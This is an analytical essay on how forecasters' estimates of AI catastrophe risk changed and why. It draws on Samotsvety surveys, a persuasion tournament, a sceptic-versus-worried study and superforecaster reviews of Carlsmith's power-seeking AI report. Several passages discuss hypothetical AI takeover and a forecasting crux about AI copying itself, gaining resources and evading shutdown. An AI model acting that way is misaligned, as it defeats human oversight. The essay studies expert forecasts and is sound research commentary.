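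Samotsvety didn't publish the five forecasters' estimates from before they joined. Those estimates would help show whether the five had started near 2% and risen to 14% because of something about the group or its reading, or had already been at 14% when they joined.

Most of the eleven had studied the same report in the same meetings, and Carlsmith wrote that report to explain why the risk might be serious. Their estimates are therefore not independent, and agreement among five people who share a source is weaker evidence than agreement among five who each found their own. Superforecasters who answered questions about the same report outside the group are a better comparison for judging whether the group learned from the report or just absorbed its view.

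After all the meetings, one member put the chance of takeover at 3% and another at 91.5%. This gap counts against strong pressure to conform, which should have narrowed it. A weaker effect is still possible, since discussion could have raised everyone's estimate while leaving them just as far apart.

The gap between the outsiders and the other six is also hard to interpret from a survey taken only once. Years in effective altruism may have raised the six members' estimates, or people who already found AI frightening may have been more likely to join the movement.

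Selection could also affect the outsiders' estimates. Someone who thinks AI risk is silly is less likely to spend several weeks discussing a long report about it or to fill in a survey afterwards. Samotsvety (2023) warned that the members who chose to take part in its next AI forecast may have been those who find AI important or interesting.

Lifland saw the reading mainly as a strength. He gave little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts, partly because he guessed that fewer than 20% of the forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report. A quick guess about a hard question isn't worth much, but counting only those who did the reading tends to leave out people who thought the subject wasn't worth the time, even though their doubts are part of the evidence.

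### Later surveys asked different questions

In January 2023, eight members forecast AGI again, this time for the research group Epoch, which was preparing a review of timelines. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. These averages imply about a 50% chance by late 2042, compared with 32% in the survey four months earlier.

The group gave several reasons for the increase. Its members had spent more time on the question, including on whether they were mostly hearing arguments from one side. They relied less on general base rates and more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems. These reasons are consistent with members having learned more about AI, and their concern about one-sided arguments suggests they were alert to the risk of simply absorbing other people's views.

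But part of the increase probably comes from a change of definition. The 2022 survey counted only AI that transforms the world. In 2023, AGI meant AI that can pass as human under questioning by judges who are trying to expose it, which could happen well before the economy changes. Definitions can shift these forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The January 2023 update didn't include a question about risk.

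In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published the next group estimates of risk, giving the probability that various threats would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The group put AI at 10%, below war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%. The six individual estimates for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%.

This 10% and the 25% from 2022 measure different things, so the lower number doesn't show that the group had become less worried. A war fought with AI weapons could kill a million people without AI taking over, and a takeover might not kill that many in any one year. The deadline also moved from 2100 to 2034.

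One forecaster's arithmetic shows how much the definition matters. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it came and a 20% chance if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This matches the highest answer in the survey. The second term, which covers futures without superintelligence, contributes 12 of the 40 percentage points. For those futures, the forecaster was thinking of risks such as misuse and AI-powered war, though the first term includes such wars too. Another participant wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI should count, so the six may not have been answering the same question.

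The group could have arrived at 10% whether its estimates of takeover risk had fallen, risen or stayed the same. Someone who still saw a 25% chance of takeover by 2100 could assign a quarter of that risk to takeovers that cause mass deaths within ten years, which makes about 6%, and add 4% for wars and misuse. Someone who had doubled their takeover estimate to 50% would also reach 10% if they assigned only an eighth of it to such takeovers and added the same 4%.

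The contributors also changed. Of the seven in 2024, only Lifland, Mann, Bilge and Sempere had answered in 2022, and one of the seven gave no figure for AI. Samotsvety didn't drop the extreme answers this time, though dropping them would have made little difference, giving 11%. It also didn't separate out the members from outside effective altruism.

The 2024 exercise was also less thorough than the precision of its estimates suggests. One participant's estimate for AI varied between 0.2% and 20%. In a reply to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, someone who appears to be Sempere called the work "pretty casual" and said it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times more effort.

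Samotsvety doesn't seem to have published another group estimate of AI risk. As of February 2026, the newest post on its blog was from October 2024. Some of its best forecasters now work with Sentinel, an organization that watches for emerging global catastrophes, but that team focuses on the short-range questions that suit this kind of forecasting. The 14% from September 2022, which predates ChatGPT, therefore remains the only published estimate of takeover risk for the group's members from outside effective altruism.

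## What happened to the estimates of other ranked forecasters who took AI jobs?

Besides Lifland, only Peter Wildeford clearly had a high general rank and then took a full-time job in AI, and his estimate has risen too. In July 2023 he gave roughly a 15% chance that AI would end humanity or its control over its own future by 2100. In June 2025 he gave 20–30%, with no end date. The whole rise could be because he expects powerful AI sooner, even if he thinks it would be no more dangerous than he did before.

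Nuño Sempere, the Samotsvety co-founder who ranked 2nd of all time on INFER, was less worried. In January 2023 he put the chance of doom at about 10% and argued that higher figures partly reflect which arguments people go looking for.

### Wildeford's doubts in 2013

Wildeford was part of effective altruism long before he was a ranked forecaster. In August 2013, while living in Oxford, one of the movement's centers, he published *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* under the name Peter Hurford (Wildeford, 2013). The essay was about projects that promise an enormous effect but offer little evidence that they work. One of his examples was Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hoped to make a future superintelligence benevolent by writing papers about it. Wildeford decided to keep giving to the charities recommended by GiveWell,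 which looks for strong evidence that a charity's work helps people.

His main reason was that plausible estimates have often been wrong. Deworming was once estimated to provide a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell checked the spreadsheets, found five errors and corrected the figure to $326.43. Since an estimate about existing pills and patients had been wrong by a factor of almost 100, he saw little reason to trust one about the effect of a donation on the far future.

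He also drew on research showing that experts predict best when the subject is stable and they get feedback, and poorly when they have to predict behavior and never find out whether they were right. Existential risk is in the second group. People also tend to overrate plans that need many things to go right. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about 35% of the time.

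Nine years later, Lifland argued nearly the opposite about Carlsmith's six steps, which he thought made people's estimates too low. The two arguments don't strictly conflict, because Wildeford was discussing whether a plan to help would work and Lifland was discussing whether a disaster would happen. But they show that risk estimates depend heavily on whether catastrophe requires a long chain of events or can happen in many ways.

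The 2013 essay contains no probability of an AI catastrophe. Wildeford agreed that the far future matters most and doubted only that donors could reliably change it. A person could hold that view while putting the risk from AI at 1% or at 30%. He clearly changed his mind about whether AI risk deserves money and attention, but the essay doesn't show that his estimate of the risk went up.

### How he came to work on AI

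Wildeford worked as a data scientist for five years, then ran Rethink Priorities, a research organization he had co-founded with Marcus Davis in 2018. It studied animal welfare, global health and long-term risks, mostly to advise funders and charities. He took up forecasting seriously, as a hobby, around the start of the pandemic. He was 40th on Metaculus's all-time leaderboard when he recorded Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter (with Peter Wildeford)* (2022). He probably recorded it in December 2021, since he talked about the Omicron variant as a few weeks old. MATS now lists him in the top 20, so his rank has improved while he has worked in AI policy.

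In his spring 2022 interview with The Inside View, *Peter Wildeford on Forecasting*, Wildeford said people should judge experts by their past predictions and pay less attention to prestige. He also said that in December 2021 he had put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 55–60%, which by his own standard earned him some trust on geopolitics.

By the time of that interview, Rethink Priorities had moved a team from nuclear risk to AI governance. The team had spent more than a year on nuclear weapons and had set up a forecasting tournament about them. It left much of this work unpublished when it switched. Wildeford called the move a strategy decision. He also said he had found *The Most Important Century* very persuasive, an essay series in which Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI. Wildeford thought the chance of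 such a transformation was hard to dismiss and that people should try to reduce the risks while they still could.

This is the closest thing to a stated reason for Wildeford's change since 2013, and it could support either learning or absorption. Karnofsky's argument was public and anyone could check it, which fits learning. But Karnofsky also helped run Open Philanthropy, which Wildeford's organization was advising on how to spend its money, and that fits absorption. A year later, in a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wildeford acknowledged that Rethink Priorities had to "follow the money" and worried that donors might steer it away from the most useful work. He was talking about which subjects his staff researched, though, not his own beliefs.

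By July 2023 the organization had decided to focus nearly all its long-term work on AI, because it judged the risk unusually large and urgent. Wildeford thought work on AI risk was more pressing than work on animal welfare, which he still supported. He gave $1,000 each to three AI policy groups and an animal charity.

In October 2024, a reader commented on Wildeford's 2013 essay to ask when and why he had changed his mind, after looking for the change in his old posts and not finding it. The interviews show only that he changed his mind between 2013 and early 2022, at least partly because of Karnofsky's essays.

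He later co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and was its chief advisory executive before becoming chief strategy officer, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. By the end of April 2026, when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026), he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan US support for policies to prepare for superintelligence.

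### Wildeford's estimates in 2023 and 2025

Wildeford's earliest detailed figures come from his July 2023 *AMA* ("ask me anything") session (Wildeford, 2023). He already oversaw AI research by then, so the figures can't show what he believed before he worked on the subject. He described seven ways the world might look at the end of 2100 and gave each a probability. The last column uses the definition of doom he gave in 2025 under Robins's post. That definition includes lasting totalitarian rule as well as extinction and control by AI.

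| The world at the end of 2100 | Probability in July 2023 | Doom by his 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar to 2023, with no explosive growth or existential disaster | 73% | No |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% | Yes |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% | No |
| AI is aligned and the future is great | 5% | No |
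| A dictatorship controls the world using AI | 4% | Yes |
| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% | Yes |
| Everyone has died from another cause, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or a different AI scenario | 2% | Only the AI scenarios |

The three clear cases add up to 14%, and the last row could bring the total to almost 16%. His 2025 estimate of 20–30% is about 4 to 16 percentage points higher than that 2023 total. With numbers this rough, a 4-point rise is hardly a change. In 2023 he called his forecast very tentative, said his views were in flux, and wasn't sure how seriously anyone should take a forecast more than 75 years ahead.

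Part of the rise may also come from the 2025 figure having no end date, since a catastrophe in 2150 would count towards it but not towards the 2023 figure.

His estimate of extinction may not have moved. In 2023 he gave 1% for extinction by a rogue AI, plus some part of the 2% for other causes. His 2025 estimate of "less than 5%" is consistent with any total in that range. In both years, he thought most of the bad outcomes would leave people alive. Greg Colbourn, a reader in 2023, said he hadn't seen this view much within effective altruism and asked what would be happening in worlds where a rogue AI was in charge and humans were still around.

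Wildeford also gave a conditional estimate in 2023. He preferred not to talk about AGI because he had trouble working out what the term meant, so he forecast AI that could cause an existential catastrophe on its own, which the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire calls "minimal menace" AI. He gave a 28% chance that such AI, if built by the end of 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

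He gave that kind of AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. He didn't give a figure for 2070, but it must have been a little over 50%. Assuming 55%, his overall risk would be

0.55 × 0.28 ≈ 15%

which agrees with the 14–16% from his list. Now suppose that by 2025 he had raised the 55% to 90% and left the 28% alone:

0.90 × 0.28 ≈ 25%

This is the middle of his newer range, so greater confidence that such AI was coming could explain the whole rise. That is only a possibility, because his 2025 comment didn't give a timeline or a reason for the increase.

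This is plausible because his 2023 forecasts gave a lot of probability to ordinary futures. He gave at least a 50% chance that minimal menace AI, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity, would exist by 2054, and a 73% chance that the world of 2100 would look broadly like 2023. Those add up to at least 123%, so he must have given at least a 23% chance to both happening, with such AI existing for nearly half a century and the economy never taking off. A forecaster who saw AI improve quickly between 2023 and 2025 might well have become less confident in that combination.

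Wildeford's timelines have moved in both directions. He pushed his date for AGI later during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which compares forecasts from fifteen people and groups. Lifland, Kokotajlo, the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did the same. Wildeford was working in AI policy at the time, and pressure to sound alarmed would have pushed him toward an earlier date. He has no published risk estimate from after this change, so nobody can check whether his 20–30% fell when his timeline got longer.

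In 2023 he said he disagreed with some people in his community who thought humanity needed an immediate and lengthy pause in AI development to survive. He thought a global moratorium was probably not politically feasible, and he worried that computing power would keep building up during a pause and make later progress more sudden and harder to control.

### Bilge, Hickman and other Samotsvety members

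Tolga Bilge answered Samotsvety's 2022 risk survey as a student, before he joined the campaign group ControlAI, but the answers are anonymous. His estimate of the risk of misaligned AI takeover could have been anything from 3% to 91.5%.

His job suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what probability he would give or whether he was already that worried in 2022.

The same problem applies to Molly Hickman and Juan Cambeiro, who also answered the survey. Neither of them clearly moved into AI, and neither did Misha Yagudin, although he and Lifland spent weeks on Carlsmith's report.

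If Samotsvety released the names behind its 2022 answers, Bilge's answer would be some of the best available evidence on whether forecasters who took AI jobs already had high risk estimates. It would show his estimate at least eight months before he became an AI campaigner.

### Sempere's case against high estimates

Sempere studied the same material as Lifland and was in the same forecasting group, but reached a much lower estimate. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), he gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He was mainly objecting to estimates such as 80% by 2070 and still thought the risk was important.

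Sempere's 10% can be compared with Lifland's 30% for 2070 if Sempere had the same deadline in mind. Lifland gave a 65% chance that the AI would be feasible, so his risk if it was feasible was 30 ÷ 65, or about 46%. Sempere gave 40%, so his was 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Lifland's estimate was about 1.6 times Sempere's for feasibility and 1.8 times for the risk if feasible, so their disagreements about timing and danger contributed about equally to the threefold gap.

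Sempere's central argument is that anyone who looks into AI risk will hear a polished case for it and a weak case against it, whichever is right, because a small, intelligent community has spent years working out why AI might be catastrophic and no community has put the same effort into working out why it might not be.

He quoted Samotsvety members discussing how this happens. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it is nonsense usually moves on to something else. Neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy experts may leave for different reasons, and few will spend years developing their objections. The people who remain will have good answers to every objection they have heard, much as a Christian apologist does to the usual objections to Christianity.

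Sempere added that believers tend to meet the doubters one at a time. Suppose the case for high risk has a weight of 20, and ten doubters each have a different objection with a weight of 3. Each doubter loses the argument by 20 to 3 and may change their mind. But if someone collected all ten objections, they would outweigh the case by 30 to 20. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the objections are independent and that the believers can't refute them.)

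He was also suspicious of the social setting. He had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and he thought leaders there treated short timelines and high risk as the rational position. He argued that taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. He had seen this at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people connected until 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on better thinking. He acknowledged that ESPR had since tried to fix the problem and that others might not draw the same lesson from his experience.

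His remaining doubts were about the arguments. Many of the early ones were about a very different kind of AI from today's deep learning systems, and he wasn't sure which still applied. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but didn't think this revealed much about the systems of the next few decades. Weaker systems might show the same dangers in a milder form first, giving people time to adapt. He also felt pressure in his circle to accept the argument that Carlsmith's step-by-step method gives estimates that are too low. He preferred to leave some probability on the simpler explanation that the estimates are low because a catastrophe really does require several separate things to happen.

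### The replies to Sempere

Other members of Samotsvety disagreed, and the passages Sempere quoted include answers to some of their objections.

One objection was that the field has its own sceptics, such as Ben Garfinkel and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The reply was that both still consider AI a very big deal, so if they count as the field's sceptics, people with stronger doubts are missing from it. This reply is only partly convincing, because Garfinkel's estimate of 0.4% is probably lower than most people outside the field would give, and anyone who read the reviews of Carlsmith's report could see his doubts.

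Another objection was that dissenters benefit from the attention they get for arguing against the consensus. The Samotsvety member who replied accepted this but doubted it outweighed the general tendency for skeptics to leave.

The argument's supporters admitted its most important limit, which is that every correct but unpopular scientific theory starts out with a few committed advocates and no equally committed critics. Evolutionary biologists, who are right, also have far better prepared answers than creationists do. Winning every debate is weak evidence for a view when its strongest opponents haven't taken part, but it isn't evidence against the view.

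The argument is therefore a reason to lower an estimate that rests on how convincing the debate feels, but it doesn't determine how far to lower it. Someone at 80% could use it to justify 60% or 10%. Sempere also worried that, because he discounted arguments for AI risk based on who produced them, he might be unable to change his mind if someone produced a good one.

He described the post as largely an argument with his own past views, which he had picked up from the rationality community between 2016 and 2019. This suggests that he had once been more worried, but he gave no earlier number, so the size of any fall in his estimate is unknown. Some of his contact with the AI-risk community made him more suspicious, which shows that such contact doesn't always pull people towards the community's views.

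Sempere now works at Sentinel, which makes him a borderline example of a forecaster who took an AI job, because Sentinel's work isn't limited to AI. In 2023 he had already written that his doubts about AI made him somewhat more concerned about other risks and more interested in protections, such as bunkers, that would help against several of them. His work at Sentinel fits those views.

### Erdil and Barnett

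Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett moved from forecasting to the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 they and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to help AI automate all human work. Without a dated leaderboard rank for each of them, Erdil and Barnett are better treated as a comparison than as ranked forecasters. The comparison is useful because they studied AI full time for years and then chose to speed up its use.

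Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with about a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He said that most people would consider 20 years very soon, but that most people in AI, including many of his colleagues at Epoch, expected it much sooner.

He started with NVIDIA's revenue. Remote work pays roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and if the company's revenue kept growing at its recent average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Such rapid growth usually slows, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he expected it to take longer.

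He also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development through software improvements alone, an assumption central to the fast takeoff in *AI 2027*. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and he thought a shortage of it would soon slow progress. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

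These forecasts are about timelines, not risk. Erdil's later date would lower his estimate of the risk by any earlier date and leave more time for safety research, but readers can't infer his p(doom) from it.

Most of the people FutureSearch followed moved their timelines earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but FutureSearch named Besiroglu as an exception.

### Did the job shape the view?

In this small group, forecasters' estimates correlate with where they work. Lifland works at an organization best known for a scenario about AI takeover, and his last clear estimate was 35–40%. Wildeford has spent several years in AI policy and gives 20–30%. Sempere gave 10% and now works on catastrophes in general. Erdil expected slower progress than most of the field and co-founded a company that sells automation.

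The estimates were already partly in this order before the forecasters took these jobs. Lifland's and Sempere's estimates were at least 25 percentage points apart around the start of 2023, when both belonged to Samotsvety and neither had his present job, so their present employers can't have caused that gap. It seems much more likely that each later chose work that suited what he already thought.

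Wildeford's case is less clear, because he gave no figures before he oversaw AI work. He had unusual control over his own job, since as co-head of Rethink Priorities he helped decide that it should focus on AI, and he then co-founded an institute for that purpose. A founder is less exposed to an employer's opinions than a new recruit, although he still depends on donors and spends his days with people who share his concerns. Wildeford had also been part of effective altruism since at least 2013, and Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* describes him as coming from the broad circle around effective altruism and AI risk. Any influence from that circle could therefore have begun many years before he took an AI job.

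Money doesn't explain Erdil's forecast well either. The founder of an automation company gains by telling investors that automation is close, but Erdil said it was probably two decades away. A belief that AI is fairly safe would be more convenient for him, since it would be hard to build such a company while expecting it to help cause a disaster. Selection could again produce the same pattern, though, because people who thought AI was very dangerous would be unlikely to start the company.

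### How many estimates rose or fell

Only two ranked forecasters, Lifland and Wildeford, have at least two comparable, dated risk estimates, and both men's estimates rose. Lifland's went from 30% to 35–40% during 2022, before he took up AI forecasting full time. Wildeford's went from about 15% to 20–30% between 2023 and 2025, when he was already in the field.

Sempere has only one dated estimate, about 10%, and a description of him moving away from a more worried view, so he can't be counted as having raised or lowered his estimate. Bilge and Hickman can't be counted from anonymous survey answers, though they may have given figures elsewhere. The count excludes Cambeiro and Yagudin because neither clearly moved into AI. It also excludes Erdil and Barnett unless someone documents their ranks.

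Both estimates rose, but two cases are very weak evidence. If each estimate had been equally likely to rise or fall, both would have risen a quarter of the time.

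## Do forecasters raise their estimates when they study AI risk without joining the field?

Most forecasters barely raise their estimates. In three exercises in 2022 and 2023, superforecasters studied the case for AI risk. Afterwards, the typical superforecaster still gave about a 1% chance or less that AI would destroy humanity this century.

The forecasters in these exercises are the nearest thing to a control group for Lifland and Wildeford. If the arguments alone could alarm a good forecaster, they should have alarmed some of this group too. Most stayed calm, but that isn't enough to conclude that the forecasters who did become alarmed absorbed their worry from colleagues, for reasons that depend on how each exercise worked.

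### The tournament that paid people to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. Over four stages, participants forecast alone and then revised their answers in teams.

The organizers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay participants for accuracy, so they also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring. They gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better, so participants had a financial motive to share their best arguments.

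The final medians for AI come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts had not materially changed each other's views after four months of discussion. Still, when asked how they would split an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, as the experts did.

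The tournament lasted four months, but AI was only one of many topics across its 59 main questions, and the organizers encouraged people to spread their attention widely. Some participants complained about low effort and baffling answers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, found that many of the others saw recent AI progress as the latest round of hype. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him admitting that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think this. He was unprepared to argue the point.

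A minority of participants were much more worried than the medians suggest. One put extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament, later raised that to somewhere in the 30s, and said the published results had hardly affected this view. It isn't clear whether this person was a superforecaster or has since worked on AI. The highest first-stage estimate from a superforecaster for extinction by 2030 was 21.9%, according to the institute's reply under its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, while the superforecasters' final median was one in a million.

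Estimates of very small probabilities are also sensitive to how the question is asked. When the organizers asked members of the public about extinction in two formats, the median answer was 5% in one and 1 in 15 million in the other. Superforecasters are more practised with numbers, but a move from 0.1% to 0.4% still deserves little weight.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because the superforecasters never properly engaged with the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, partly to test this. They chose eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well.

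The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Several of the eleven had strong public forecasting records, so both groups may have included good forecasters.

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics were asked to read *The Most Important Century*, the essays that Wildeford had found so persuasive, and most of them put questions to specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view.

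The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but the sceptics' arguments explain few of these changes. Three of the six cited policy responses and growing public concern about AI. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, so that person had hardly become less worried. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

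Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates. Lifland and Yagudin discussed Carlsmith's report for about 30 hours, and the median sceptic put in more than twice that. (The comparison flatters the sceptics somewhat, because it leaves out the pair's reading time and the four years that Lifland had already spent around the subject.)

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments roughly as the other side did. The sceptics thought extinction by 2100 would need many things to go wrong quickly, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories about AI deserve little weight without real examples. The worried group thought survival would need many things to go right, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large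 mammals on most continents.

### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The table shows group medians. The starting estimates of catastrophe risk were 25% for the worried group and 0.10% for the sceptics.

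| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
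| Most people who have studied the problem accept a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

The sceptics wanted demonstrations. If testers found the abilities in the first row, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, it would rise to 1.3%. Both are large proportional increases, but even after two such disasters the median sceptic's estimate would remain far below the worried group's.

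If someone worked out in theory how to make AI safe, the worried group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics gave no weight to the theoretical danger, so a theoretical solution gives them little reason to lower their estimate.

The question in the first row was one of the best for bringing the groups together, but the researchers calculated that its answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. One reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

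Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their estimates if other superforecasters did, but not if safety researchers did. The worried group would change theirs a lot if safety researchers did, and less if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect peers they trust to change their minds for good reasons, though they couldn't rule out simple conformity. If deferring to like-minded people is a sign of absorption, the sceptics showed it as much as the worried group did.

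Paul Christiano, one of the five named researchers, has so far given the worried group no reason to worry less. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His statement doesn't settle the question, which depends on what at least three of the five say by 2030.

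### Where the two sides came closer

The groups agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The two groups also gave similar estimates of the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, that misaligned AI would halve the population, or that AI would leave people with very low well-being. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

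A sceptic's 0.12% estimate therefore covers only this century. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Several sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high.

### Good Judgment's reviewers and Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment's exercise is a closer comparison with Lifland and Samotsvety because it also used Carlsmith's report. Superforecasters reviewed the argument individually, then discussed it on a shared platform where others joined in, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* but doesn't report how many hours the reviewers studied his argument or what they believed before reading it.

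The forecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. Splitting the six steps in Carlsmith's report into two halves shows where they disagreed with him and Lifland. The first three concern building dangerous AI, and the last three concern how bad its failures would be.

| | First three steps | Last three steps | All six multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 42% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
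| Carlsmith's original figures | 21% | 25% | 5% |
| Lifland, by 2070 | 44% | 68% | 30% |

(The superforecasters' product is lower than their stated 1% because multiplying the median for each step needn't give the median of people's overall estimates.)

On the first half of the argument, the superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith and almost exactly matched Lifland, so they had evidently accepted much of it. But they gave only a 5% chance that very damaging failures would lead to the disempowerment of all humanity, while Lifland gave 80%. They also gave only 40% to the last step, that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Even with Lifland's 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would have been only about 0.5%.

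Samotsvety's five outsiders gave 14% for misaligned takeover by 2100. The nearest figure for Good Judgment's reviewers is the product of their estimates for the first five steps, about 0.5% by 2070. The extra 30 years can't plausibly explain most of that gap, which is a problem for the idea that Samotsvety's forecasters simply learned from the report.

Different timelines don't explain the gap either. The Good Judgment group gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Samotsvety's outsiders gave 23% for any existential catastrophe from AI under the same condition. Their question was broader because it included misuse, but the difference is still large. Either Samotsvety's discussions added something that the report lacked, or the people who joined the group were already more inclined to believe in a high risk.

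Good Judgment labelled its reviewers as AI experts or non-experts, and Carlsmith published a spreadsheet of their individual answers. His summary gives a single median for everyone, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters who knew AI best were more worried than the rest. In the 2022 tournament the AI experts were clearly more worried, but technical knowledge may not have been the reason. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

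Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. So people who are worried about AI risk can also study the opposing case without changing their estimates much.

### Can these groups serve as a control group?

The argument for absorption is that capable people studied the case for AI risk for weeks without becoming alarmed, so something other than that case must have alarmed Lifland and Wildeford.

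This argument doesn't account for differences in what persuades people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. A forecaster who finds such arguments convincing may raise their estimate after reading them and then look for a job in the field. That would be learning followed by selection, and it wouldn't require pressure from colleagues.

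The sceptics in the 2023 study were also people on whom the arguments had already failed once. Suppose that one in five superforecasters would become alarmed if they studied AI risk closely, and that the tournament had already alarmed half of those. The researchers, choosing from those who remained calm, would get a group in which only one in nine was still persuadable. The chance that none of nine such people would become alarmed is

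(8/9)⁹ ≈ 35%

No sceptic ended above 2%, but this result would be unsurprising even if a fifth of all superforecasters were open to persuasion.

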